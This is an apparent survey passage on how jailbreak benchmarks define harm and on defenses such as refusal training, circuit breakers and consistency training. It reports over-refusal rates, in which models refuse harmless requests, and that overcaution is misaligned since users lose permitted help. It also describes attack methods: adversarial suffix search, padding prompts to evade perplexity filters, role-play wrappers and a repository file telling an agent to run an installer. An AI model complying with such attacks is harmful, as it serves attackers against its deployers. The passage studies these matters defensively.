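*L*<sub>away</sub> = −log(1 − *f*(*t* | *x*))

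*L*<sub>toward</sub> = −log *f*(*t*<sub>refusal</sub> | *x*)

The value of the first formula falls as the unwanted answer becomes less likely, and the value of the second falls as a fixed refusal sentence becomes more likely. Neither formula refers to harm, so the training teaches the model to refuse whatever requests are on the list. If a developer filled the list with requests for pancake recipes, the model would learn to refuse those. With a list of harmful requests, the method worked well for its time. Three versions of a strong automated attack succeeded against the trained model on average a quarter as often as against the next most robust model.

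### Where benchmarks get their lists

A jailbreak benchmark needs a list of things a model should not do. *HarmBench* lists 510 harmful behaviors, written by hand with the guidance of a GPT-4 summary of the use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. It aims for behaviors that most reasonable people would not want from a public chatbot, and it excludes or changes requests that many people might make for good reasons. Code for encrypting files, for example, is useful to security developers as well as to extortionists. This filtering makes the list less controversial, but it also removes many of the requests on which specifications are most likely to differ.

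In one jailbreak benchmark, 100 of the 510 behaviors are requests for copyrighted content. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* objects to scoring copyright as a security matter. Some developers never trained their models to withhold existing text, and those models may reproduce it without any attack. If the benchmark reports only one overall score, this design choice looks like a weakness under attack.

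*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) takes its ten categories of harmful behavior from OpenAI's usage policies alone. Of its 100 behaviors, 55 are original and the rest come from earlier collections, including 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. Testing another company's model on this benchmark therefore measures it partly against OpenAI's rules.

The team also wrote a harmless counterpart for each behavior, to catch models that refuse too much. For example, the counterpart to a request for a fake charity's business plan is a request for a description of businesses that have misused donations. Chao and colleagues concede that some of the harmless requests are borderline and that providers might disagree about whether to refuse them. A provider that deliberately refuses such a request still gets a worse over-refusal score.

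Laws might seem a more neutral source than a company's policy. In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) compared existing lists of AI harms, then tied their own categories to US and international law. Their chemical weapons category, for instance, refers to a US statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention. They say this lets them assess more objective risks instead of relying on "subjective, moral definitions of harm".

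The law still leaves much of the specification open. Knight and colleagues note that citing a law does not mean that a model's response breaks it. To turn a category into a score, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each of 500 adversarial prompts, such as whether the response names specific ingredients. The team also consulted the use policies of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic for these questions, so the companies' rules still influenced the scoring. The team left out offensive hacking, partly because it saw no objective risk threshold for automated scoring.

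MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, chose its list of 12 hazards by consensus in a working group open to anyone. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the hazards and tells human graders to apply the written policy whatever their own views. Some of the rules show how specific such a policy has to be. Medical or legal advice is acceptable with a disclaimer and unacceptable without one, whether or not it is correct. A character in a story may urge an accomplice to rob a bank, but the chatbot may not encourage a robbery in its own voice. The school with the homework helper would need a stricter rule about stories, because it wants to forbid a play in which a teacher reads out the answers.

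MLCommons also lets organizations that use its standard leave out two hazard categories, sexual content and specialized advice. Ghosh and colleagues call these hazards "contextual" and point out that erotic writing may be a desired feature in one product and unacceptable in a product for children. The other ten hazards are meant as a minimum for everyone, and MLCommons expects some providers to be stricter.

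These lists overlap a good deal. HarmBench, FORTRESS, AILuminate and Reflection's tests all include chemical and biological weapons, so someone concerned only with those weapons can expect broadly similar rules from each. The dependence on a specification therefore matters little in practice for these weapons, but much more for copyright, medical advice and explicit fiction.

### When an answer counts as a success

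After choosing the requests, researchers have to decide which answers count. The usual score is the attack success rate. In *HarmBench*, the rate for a behavior *y* is

ASR = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*<sub>*T*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *y*).

There are *N* attack prompts *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, and *f*<sub>*T*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the first *T* words or word fragments of the model's response. The judge *c* returns 1 if the response shows the behavior *y* and 0 if it doesn't. The specification enters through the choice of *y* and *c*. When earlier researchers scored responses by searching for set phrases, changing *T* alone could move the attack success rate by up to 30%.

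The two benchmarks differ in what *c* should measure. Under *HarmBench*'s criteria, an attack succeeds if the model clearly attempts the request, even if the code it writes doesn't work, because the researchers want to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill. Knight and colleagues ask whether a response could give someone more help in causing harm than they could easily get elsewhere. A confident but useless answer therefore counts as a successful attack under *HarmBench*'s criteria but may score low under Knight and colleagues'. I expect a company worried about bad publicity to prefer the *HarmBench* approach and a security agency to prefer the other.

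In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that a successful attack was much easier to define for image classifiers, because researchers only had to compare the predicted label with the correct one. With a chatbot, even human judges struggle without expert knowledge, since they can't tell, for example, whether instructions for a weapon would work.

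They also report an opposing view, that jailbreaks may be simpler in principle than adversarial images because a classifier has to use every label in the right circumstances, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain behavior in all circumstances. This is a fair point about absolute prohibitions, but most of the rules above depend on context. A model that has to discuss the history of chemical warfare without helping anyone produce a chemical weapon faces much the same difficulty as the classifier.

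According to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, an attack success rate is meaningful only if researchers first specify three things: criteria *s* that define which responses are undesirable, a distribution *D* of the goals an attacker might have, and the conditions *C* of the attack, such as the attacker's resources. If a company's policy governs the system, *s* is the verdict an expert would give on whether a response violates that policy. The judge that scores responses in the test only approximates *s*, often poorly.

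Two rates that rest on different criteria or goals may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to testing a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the three-year rate for the old treatment. They also give the example of a precise specification that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Researchers could measure violations almost perfectly, but the specification would be useless because the word has nothing to do with safety.

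### How far scores move with the judge

People agree fairly well on whether a model has refused. Reflection had three people classify each of 600 responses. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.6 for the detailed categories and 0.8 when refusals and pivots were combined. The company's automated judge matched the majority human label 91.5% of the time. This check does not cover whether a request deserved a refusal, because that is decided beforehand, when the request is labeled.

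Language models are less reliable at judging harmful compliance than over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had two language models from different developers judge the responses of 21 open-weight models. The judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, so they almost always agreed on which models refused too much. For harmful compliance, the correlation was only 0.356. One model's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% according to the first judge and 1.12% according to the second. The judges disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute this to the lack of an agreed definition of harmful compliance, which leaves each judge to apply its own threshold.

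The choice of judge can change a published score considerably, making an attack look nearly useless or very effective on the same model responses. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges on 596 responses that people had labeled. One general chat model flagged 6% of the responses people considered harmful, and another flagged 65%. A classifier built for the task flagged 97%, but about one in six of all the responses it flagged was harmless.

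Earlier, Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 examples. Simple text matching matched the majority vote of three experts on 56% of them, and the best language model matched it on 90.7%. High average agreement in one test doesn't guarantee it in another. In a small study for *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), HarmBench's judge matched human labels on 82% of responses in one comparison and 90% in another, while a judge called ShieldLM matched them on 69% and 79%.

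*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results, based on 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and found that, on average, four common judges were only slightly better than chance at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. To save labor, people labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result applies to these hard cases. The same judges would presumably do better on a sample full of plain refusals.

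*A Coin Flip for Safety* also explains how a judge's mistakes can inflate an attack's success rate. One attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response the judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in a thousand, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten false successes even against a model that never produced a harmful response. The paper recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful.

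A better judge can fix errors such as calling gibberish harmful, which is wrong under any sensible specification. But if two judges disagree about an answer that gives half of the requested information along with a warning, each may be applying a reasonable rule, and someone has to decide which rule the developer meant. Detailed rules seem to help. With the yes-or-no questions in FORTRESS, a panel of three language models reached 92% precision and found 94% of what people had marked as harmful. Knight and colleagues used different prompts and models from the other studies, so the comparison is loose.

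Rando and colleagues describe a defense that runs the benchmark's judge on each of the system's outputs and withholds whatever the judge flags. This system would get a perfect safety score by definition, but it would still let through every harmful answer the judge misses, and the benchmark could not detect those answers.

### The same answers under two rulebooks

Scores can change even if every judge is perfect. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 100 disguised requests, 50 for help with weapons and 50 for explicit fiction. The chatbot answers 10 of the weapons requests and 20 of the fiction requests and refuses the rest. If the rulebook forbids both, the attack success rate is 30%.

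If the rulebook instead allows explicit fiction, the fiction requests are oddly worded requests for permitted content rather than attacks. Attack success is then 10 out of 50, or 20%. The 30 refusals of fiction, which used to count as successful defenses, are now over-refusals, at a rate of 60%.

The rulebook also affects which defense looks better. One defense might block all the fiction and leave the weapons answers alone, and another might stop half of the weapons answers and leave the fiction alone:

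| | Attack success, fiction forbidden | Attack success, fiction allowed | Over-refusal, fiction allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Blocks all fiction | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Stops half of the weapons answers | 25% | 10% | 60% |

Blocking the fiction looks like by far the better defense under the first rulebook, but under the second it adds no security and makes the model refuse every allowed request in the test. Researchers who know only that a defense cut attack success from 30% to 10% can't tell whether it would help a developer who allows fiction.

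Something similar happens with real models, on a smaller scale. Reflection tested Beam and other open models on requests in its 15 categories, about half of them from conversations in which the user tries to get around the model's safeguards. Beam refused or pivoted on 96.0% of the harmful requests for adult sexual content, its highest rate in any category. Another model, Muse Glimmer, did so on 71.4%, its lowest. Across all categories, Beam averages 88.9% and Muse Glimmer 85.7%, but leaving out adult sexual content cuts the gap roughly in half. In the three categories for biological, chemical, and radiological and nuclear weapons, Muse Glimmer averages 88.1% and Beam 85.8%. Differences this small may be partly chance, but a developer who forbids only help with such weapons could rank the two models differently from Reflection.

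*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* recommends testing each type of harm separately, which would let readers redo this arithmetic for their own rulebook. Separate tests would not determine where the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests lies within a category. Reflection sorts requests into clearly harmless, gray but permissible, gray but harmful, and clearly harmful, and half of its single-turn test prompts fall into the two gray groups. Beam refused or pivoted on 94.7% of the clearly harmful requests and 83.4% of the gray requests that Reflection considers harmful. A developer who considered those gray requests permissible would count the 83.4% as over-refusal.

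## Separating the definition of unsafe output from its enforcement

Someone who protects a model has to define which outputs are forbidden and then enforce that definition. The best argument that robustness research can be neutral depends on these being separate jobs. If they are, researchers can study enforcement by replacing the disputed rule with an arbitrary one, such as a ban on the word "purple". Developers disagree about gray requests, but hardly anyone can disagree about whether a text contains that word. What researchers learn this way should be useful even to people who would never agree on the real rule.

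Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Jailbreaking is Best Solved by Definition*, based an experiment on this idea. In their account, an attacker can beat a defense by getting an unsafe output that the defender's definition leaves out, or one that the definition covers but the defense fails to stop. After an ordinary jailbreak it is often hard to tell which of these happened, so they chose a definition without gaps to ensure that any failure was one of enforcement.

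### The Purple Problem

Under their rule, an output is unsafe if and only if it contains "purple" or "Purple". They used three 7-billion-parameter chat models and had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions containing the word, such as "Which NBA team wears purple?", keeping 285 for testing. Without a defense, the models avoided the word in 11% to 15% of their answers.

The team then trained the models with *direct preference optimization*, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred answer never contained the word "purple", and the other always did. On the test questions, the trained models avoided the word 100% of the time, and a tenth of the training data would have been enough for this result. When asked what color red and blue make, one model answered that it is a color "intermediate between the two".

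The researchers then attacked the fine-tuned models by adding a suffix to questions, a long string of mostly meaningless word fragments. A program used the model's weights to search for a suffix that would make the model start its answer with "Purple". With these suffixes, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

An obvious remedy is to include the suffixes in training. Kim and colleagues generated 30 suffixes for each model, trained on 20 of them, and tested on the other 10. The retrained models avoided the word about 100% of the time. But when the team repeated the search against the retrained models, it found new suffixes that lowered the rates to 8.7%, 0% and 7.7%.

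Three defenses that work on the prompt, added to models that already had preference training, also failed. The first rejects prompts that look improbable as ordinary text, which catches the gibberish suffixes. The team got around it by putting a paragraph about a man buying groceries in front of the question five times, so that the prompt as a whole looked ordinary. The second has a language model reword each prompt, and the team asked that model to repeat the suffix exactly. The third shows the model four examples of refusing a question about purple. The table gives the share of answers without the word "purple", as a range across the three models.

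| Defense | Ordinary questions | Optimized suffixes | Attacks adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 100% | 3.5% or less | not needed |
| Adversarial training | 99–100% | about 100% | 0–8.7% |
| Rewording the prompt | 100% | 99.6–100% | 10–38% |
| Examples of refusals | 100% | 0–100% | 0–6.7% |
| Rejecting improbable prompts | 100% | 100% | 0–24% |
| Filtering the output | 100% | 100% | 100% |

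The filter in the last row searches the finished answer for the word and withholds any answer that contains it. It can't fail under this definition, and it is easy to program. Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on definitions. An output filter is already a strong defense if the definition is good, though it requires some extra computation, and no method of enforcement can succeed without a good definition. This conclusion is awkward for anyone who hopes to leave the definition to other people, because the experiment that most cleanly separates definition from enforcement also suggests that enforcement is easier.

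They also tried the defense that Rando and colleagues describe, which withholds any output that a benchmark's own judge flags. On a benchmark for toxic language, this cut measured toxicity to zero for all five models they considered, with no loss on ordinary reading questions. But when they used the judge from HarmBench as the filter, it enforced a bad definition of unsafe output without error, rejecting 64.3% of one model's answers to the same reading questions.

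The review *SoK* (2026) notes that programs such as FORGE, which check an AI agent's actions against a policy, may also miss hazards that the policy omits.

### How far the failures have lasted

The purple results date from 2024 and come from models that were small even then. Later training has done better with rules that are almost as arbitrary. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on tasks with instructions such as "include the word 'kiwi'", "use only letters", or "never reveal a certain PIN". Each task came with a short program that checked the answer. During training, an attacking model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule and revised them based on which ones worked, so the attacks kept adapting as GPT-5-Mini improved.

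In some tasks, the model might instead receive a password with a note that it was not confidential, and refusing to reveal it counted as a failure. Without such tasks, a model could score well by refusing whenever it saw a password.

The model's robustness against people who adapted their attacks to its defenses rose from 63.8% before training to 88.2% after. This is much better than the single-digit rates in the purple experiment, but those defenses faced a program that used the model's weights to search for a suffix, which people writing messages can't do. The newer result shows that training can enforce simple rules fairly well against human attackers, but not how the model would do against the kind of search that broke the purple defenses.

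### From an easy rule to a hard one

The purple rule only forbids one particular word, so wrong labels or unclear cases can't explain a failure to enforce it. If a method can't keep a model from writing that word, it seems unlikely to keep the model from giving help that is harder to recognize as harmful. Kim and colleagues say their results cast serious doubt on whether the same methods would work for more complicated definitions.

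This inference is reasonable, but a rule that is easy to state may still be hard to enforce. An attacker only has to get the model to output "purple", a common word that the questions already contained. Getting instructions for making a poison requires many correct steps in a row, and Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that each step gives the defender another chance to interrupt. A defense might therefore be worse at blocking the word "purple" than at blocking instructions for making a poison.

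There is also some evidence that following simple rules and refusing harmful requests are different skills. For *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023), Mu, Chen and colleagues wrote 14 scenarios containing 19 rules in total. In one, the model receives a secret key and must not repeat it to the user. A few lines of code compare the model's answer with the key or with a required phrase, so no judge has to interpret the answer. The team tested two model families, Llama-2 and Gemma, whose developers had released both a base version and a chat version with additional safety training. The chat versions followed the rules considerably worse than the base versions did.

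Part of the explanation may be that those models had learned to refuse too much. When users directly asked the smallest Llama-2 chat model to break a rule, it scored 8.2 out of 10 on rules that prohibit something but only 0.2 on rules that require something. Whatever the cause, a developer who had tested only on harmful requests would not have noticed the problem.

Similar failures occur with rules other than the ban on the word "purple". When Mu and colleagues ran the same kind of suffix search against their own rules, the share of direct requests on which the model Vicuna kept to the prohibitions fell from 69.6% to 17.0%. On balance, a method's failure on an easy rule is a good reason to distrust it until someone has tested it on the hard one.

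Success on an easy rule predicts much less. The output filter enforces the purple rule perfectly, but for any other rule it is only as good as the definition it is given. Training, however, sometimes generalizes further than one might expect. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 475 plain requests to break their rules, each answered with a refusal. The smallest Llama-2 chat model's score on prohibitions then rose from 5.0 to 9.6 out of 10 under tricks it had not trained on, such as role-play and disguised requests. Training and testing used the same rules, so this shows generalization to new attacks but not to new rules.

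In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) also changed the rules. They built 9,544 unusual conflicts between a system prompt and a user's message. In one, the system prompt tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user tells it to swap the capital and small letters of the system prompt. The right response is the user's message inside the tags. A program can compute both the right and the wrong response, so the researchers needed no human labels.

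After training on these puzzles, two models resisted conflicting instructions much better on four benchmarks of more realistic tasks. The ratio of each model's performance with a conflict to its performance without one rose by 34.3 points for one model and 19.4 for the other. In one test, the user asked for an analysis of a code repository that contained a file with an instruction to run an installer. The original model tried to run the installer, while the trained model summarized the repository and asked first. Chen and colleagues did not test the trained models against attacks optimized for them, a test that the adversarially trained purple models failed.

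Guo and colleagues report a similar transfer to safety. When they put a safety policy in GPT-5-Mini's system prompt, training on the kiwi and PIN rules reduced unsafe behavior from 6.6% to 0.7% without making the model less helpful on those tests. This is the best evidence so far that practice with arbitrary rules helps a model follow the rules people care about.

### The rule behind the arbitrary rules

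It helps to look at what these models learned. Both teams trained an *instruction hierarchy*, an order of authority among the sources of a model's instructions. Guo and colleagues rank the system prompt first, then the application's developer, then the user, and last the text that comes back from tools such as a search engine. Each source *i*, taken in this order, defines a set *C*<sub>*i*</sub> of responses it would accept. If *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the set of responses still allowed before the model considers source *i*, then

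*B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>*i*</sub> if the two sets have a response in common, and *B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> if they don't.

Suppose the homework helper's system prompt forbids finished answers. If a pupil asks for an explanation in rhyme, the model should give one, because it can do so without giving a finished answer. If the pupil asks for just the answer, the model should ignore that request, because no response can satisfy both the request and the system prompt.

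The formula determines whose instructions take priority but leaves the content of *C*<sub>*i*</sub> open, so that content can come from any specification that someone can put into a prompt. Someone who thinks an assistant should side with its user against the company that deployed it would want a different ranking. In the tag puzzle, Chen and colleagues mark the response that obeys the system prompt as correct, and swapping the two labels would train the model to obey the user instead. Although the puzzles are arbitrary, the ranking is a decision about whom the system should serve, so it is part of an alignment target.

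Success with two levels of authority also doesn't guarantee success with more. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on coding tasks with 6, 8 and 12 levels while keeping fixed the number of instructions the model ultimately had to satisfy. Every model's accuracy fell as the levels and conflicts increased.

### Words, colors and injuries

Unlike most real specifications, the purple rule applies to the output alone. Kim and colleagues say that whether a response is unsafe could in general depend on the prompt, but they consider only strings that are harmful whatever the prompt. For the homework helper, "x = 7" is forbidden as the answer to an assigned exercise but fine in a worked example, so a filter that checks only the output can't distinguish the two cases. Enforcement also has to let acceptable responses through, and someone has to decide which responses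 those are.

Even the purple rule raised a question of scope when Kim and colleagues tested it in French. They translated their questions and counted an answer as a failure if it contained "violet", the French word for purple. The models with preference training avoided "violet" in 98% to nearly 100% of their answers, partly because the team had used French questions to choose among trained versions. The researchers describe this as remarkably good generalization. But the written rule forbids only the English word, so the result is a success only if the intended rule was about the color.

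After adversarial training on English suffixes, the three models avoided "violet" in only 68%, 25% and 73% of their answers. Kim and colleagues treat this drop as a loss of robustness, which is right if the rule concerns the color, but under the rule as written, the models lost an unnecessary restriction.

Mechanical checks can also be too narrow. In Mu and colleagues' scenarios, the program checks for an exact match, so if the secret password is "Open Sesame", a model that tells the user "open sesame" passes the test even though it has revealed the secret.

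Redwood's injury rule is closer to real specifications because people have to interpret it. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries because contractors without special expertise could recognize them and small models could handle the task. A new sentence meets their written definition if, on the most natural reading, it introduces an injury to a living person or animal that is at least bad enough to leave a bruise or a cut. A sentence also counts if it reveals that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would expect. Illness and death count as injuries.

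Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. Contractors took 44 minutes on average to find a sentence that got past the trained version, compared with 20 minutes for the original. With a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, they took 26 minutes for the trained version and 13 for the original.

Some of the remaining attacks worked because they were borderline cases under the definition. One researcher rated ten examples for each classifier by how blatant the injury was. For the original classifier, the most blatant was a line revealing that a character had lost a hand. For the final version, it was a scene in the afterlife in which a woman sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died. Two people labeling the same text disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary examples but on 10.2% of adversarial ones.

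This is a serious limitation of the purple experiment as a model of real defenses. When a defense blocks the obvious violations, attackers look for cases that are harder to classify, so the exact position of the boundary matters more. Better enforcement of a rule about injuries or dangerous advice therefore creates more work for whoever maintains the definition. The purple rule has no hard-to-classify cases as long as everyone sticks to the English word.

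Whether a program can check a rule also affects which methods researchers can use. Redwood's team tried to train a language model to write attacks and failed, partly because no program could check whether a sentence described an injury. Guo and colleagues could train against an automated attacker because they had excluded ambiguous tasks that a program can't grade, including jailbreaks. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) also uses conflicts with checkable answers. These choices are sensible, but they mean researchers know most about enforcing the rules that are easiest to check.

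Kim and colleagues expect the gaps in an imperfect definition to persist whichever method enforces it, and warn that the method may add gaps of its own. The two kinds of gap are especially hard to tell apart when a developer teaches a rule through examples without writing it down. If the resulting model answers a borderline request, it may have misapplied the rule or learned a slightly different one from the examples.

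### Knowing the attack and knowing the target

Some defenses need no examples of the attacks they are meant to stop, but they still need a specification. This is easy to miss, especially since researchers describe such defenses as "attack-agnostic".

Zou and colleagues use this term for *circuit breakers*, which act on a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. They reason that users can ask for bomb-making instructions in countless ways, but the model must pass through similar internal states to write those instructions. If training disrupts those states, the wording of the request shouldn't matter.

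The method takes two sets of examples. One contains text that should trigger the circuit breaker, and the other contains text that the model should still be able to handle normally. Let *r*(*x*) be the original model's representation of an example *x*, and *r*′(*x*) that of the model in training. For a forbidden example *x*<sub>*s*</sub> and an allowed example *x*<sub>*r*</sub>, training reduces

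*L*<sub>*s*</sub> = max(0, cos(*r*(*x*<sub>*s*</sub>), *r*′(*x*<sub>*s*</sub>)))

*L*<sub>*r*</sub> = ‖*r*(*x*<sub>*r*</sub>) − *r*′(*x*<sub>*r*</sub>)‖.

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first formula therefore pushes the new representation of forbidden text away from the old one until the two are at right angles, and the model typically stops partway or writes nonsense. The second formula keeps the representation of allowed text close to what it was.

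The attack success rate, averaged over direct requests and nine kinds of attack, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for one model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for another, although neither had trained on those attacks. These figures may be too optimistic. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) modified one of the attacks, which alters the numbers that represent the input instead of its words, and the modified attack succeeded every time.

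Zou and colleagues say that a defender must cover "a well defined set" of bad outputs but does not have to identify every input that could produce them. They trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm. Each model was well protected in its own category, and its protection in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to that one. Training on the narrow category of cybercrime generalized less than training on harmful and illegal activities in general.

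According to the paper, circuit breakers also offer no protection when someone uses a chatbot to label images and an attacker wants it to give the wrong label, because no label is harmful in itself. They are designed for content that the model should never produce, so they cannot enforce a specification that permits a label for one picture and forbids it for another.

*Latent adversarial training* goes a step further, because it needs no examples of the harmful behavior either. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, disturb the model's internal representations during training instead of its inputs. The idea is that a disturbance inside the model may set off a failure even if nobody can find an input that does. If *f* is the part of the model before the disturbance and *g* the part after it, the training solves

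min<sub>*θ*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*δ*<sub>*i*</sub></sub> *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *δ*<sub>*i*</sub>), *y*<sub>*i*</sub>), with ‖*δ*<sub>*i*</sub>‖ ≤ *ε*.

For each example *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, an adversary looks for the disturbance *δ*<sub>*i*</sub>, no larger than *ε*, that most increases the loss *L*, which compares the model's output with the correct output *y*<sub>*i*</sub>. The training then adjusts the model's weights *θ* to reduce that loss. The formula depends on a specification through *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, although it contains no attack or list of harms. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that depends on the specification more openly, because it aims the disturbances at particular harmful behaviors.

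Casper and colleagues tested the method on image classification, text generation, and Redwood's injury data. It clearly outperformed ordinary adversarial training on images, against 18 kinds of attack the models had not trained on, but its advantage on the injury data was only about 1% on a combined measure of accuracy and robustness. They also warn that robustness training can backfire, since ordinary adversarial training with small pixel changes often made their image classifier more vulnerable to other attacks.

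For the injury data, Redwood's contractors supplied each label *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, and Casper and colleagues followed Redwood in counting every example marked "unsure" as an injury. If they had counted those examples as harmless, the same procedure would have trained the classifier to allow them, no matter how strong the adversary was.

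## Training a model to be consistent instead of correct

Latent adversarial training needs no list of harms, but it still needs a correct output for every example. *Consistency training* seems to need neither. It trains a model to respond to an altered prompt as it responds to the unaltered one, using its own response to the unaltered prompt as the training target. In effect, this turns the prediction-change definition of robustness into a training method. It suits defense against jailbreaks because a model often refuses a plain request but answers the same request when a user presents it as fiction.

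In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried two versions of the idea on four open-weight Gemma models and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They targeted both jailbreaks and *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They call the plain request the *clean* prompt and the altered one the *wrapped* prompt.

### Matching words and matching activations

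The first method, *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), comes from earlier work on sycophancy. For the homework helper, it would go like this:

1. The developers ask the model for the answer to exercise 7 and record its response, a polite refusal.
2. They wrap the same request in a jailbreak, such as the play in which a teacher reads out the answer key.
3. They fine-tune the model to give the recorded refusal when it receives the wrapped prompt.

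If *y* is the recorded response and *p*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the probability that the model assigns to it with weights *θ*, training reduces

*L*<sub>BCT</sub> = −log *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *x*<sub>wrapped</sub>).

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model being trained must generate *y* just before training starts. Irpan and colleagues do not count training on answers from an older model or a human writer as consistency training.

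The second method, *activation consistency training* (ACT), compares the model's internal representations, or activations, instead of its words. Let *h*<sub>*θ*,*t*,*l*</sub>(*x*) be the activations at layer *l* of the model and position *t* of the prompt *x* in the model being trained, and *h*<sub>0,*t*,*l*</sub>(*x*) those in the original model. ACT reduces the squared distance between them, averaged over layers and positions:

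*L*<sub>ACT</sub> = mean<sub>*t*,*l*</sub> ‖*h*<sub>*θ*,*t*,*l*</sub>(*x*<sub>wrapped</sub>) − *h*<sub>0,*t*,*l*</sub>(*x*<sub>clean</sub>)‖².

Training was unstable when the team compared activations at every position, so they compared only the activations for the ending that both prompts share. Those activations still depend on all the earlier text, including the wrapping. But if a jailbreak adds text at the end, the shared ending may shrink to little more than the marker that closes the prompt, which makes the method less effective.

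The team first tested whether matching activations would help. They copied the clean prompt's activations into a small Gemma model while it read a prompt in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49% without the copying. ACT tries to train the model to produce such activations by itself.

### What the methods achieved

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench and wrapped them in several ways, such as role-play or a long list of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They measured attack success on two other collections of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and over-refusal on harmless requests that look harmful, taken from XSTest and WildJailbreak.

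| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ClearHarm attack success | WildguardTest attack success | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Averaged over each pair of tests, attacks succeeded 57.5% of the time against the original model, 38.1% after ACT, and 5.7% after BCT. The original model answered 93.8% of the harmless requests, compared with 88.3% after ACT and 75.5% after BCT. BCT therefore stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that used to work, but the model also stopped answering about a fifth of the harmless requests it used to answer. The two sets of harmless requests are small, with 86 and 105 prompts, and ordinary users rarely send requests that look so suspicious.

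Irpan and colleagues expect that adding training examples of harmless requests paired with helpful answers would reduce the over-refusals. This is standard practice and would probably work. But somebody would have to decide which suspicious-looking requests are harmless, and consistency training was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 67.8% of questions without either method, 79.5% with BCT, and 80.1% with ACT.

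In BCT, the model copies a fixed set of answers, which may teach it the particular wording instead of the general lesson. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model answer the wrapped prompt itself at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then scores each word fragment *y*<sub>*t*</sub> of that answer. Training reduces the difference

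*δ*<sub>*t*</sub> = log *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>, *x*<sub>wrapped</sub>) − log *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>, *x*<sub>clean</sub>),

where *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the answer so far. If the model starts to comply with a jailbreak, the frozen copy finds those words very unlikely, and training discourages them.

The researchers also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, allowing up to 40 attempts per harmful request. Attacks succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests against the three undefended models. The success rates were 16.9%, 12.0% and 0% after BCT, and 0%, 1.2% and 0% after the new method.

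The title calls the capability loss "minimal", which understates it for one of the three models. Qwen3-8B's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 57.1% to 37.9% after training against jailbreaks. But BCT caused a larger drop in another model, whose score on the same questions fell from 62.6% to 3.5%.

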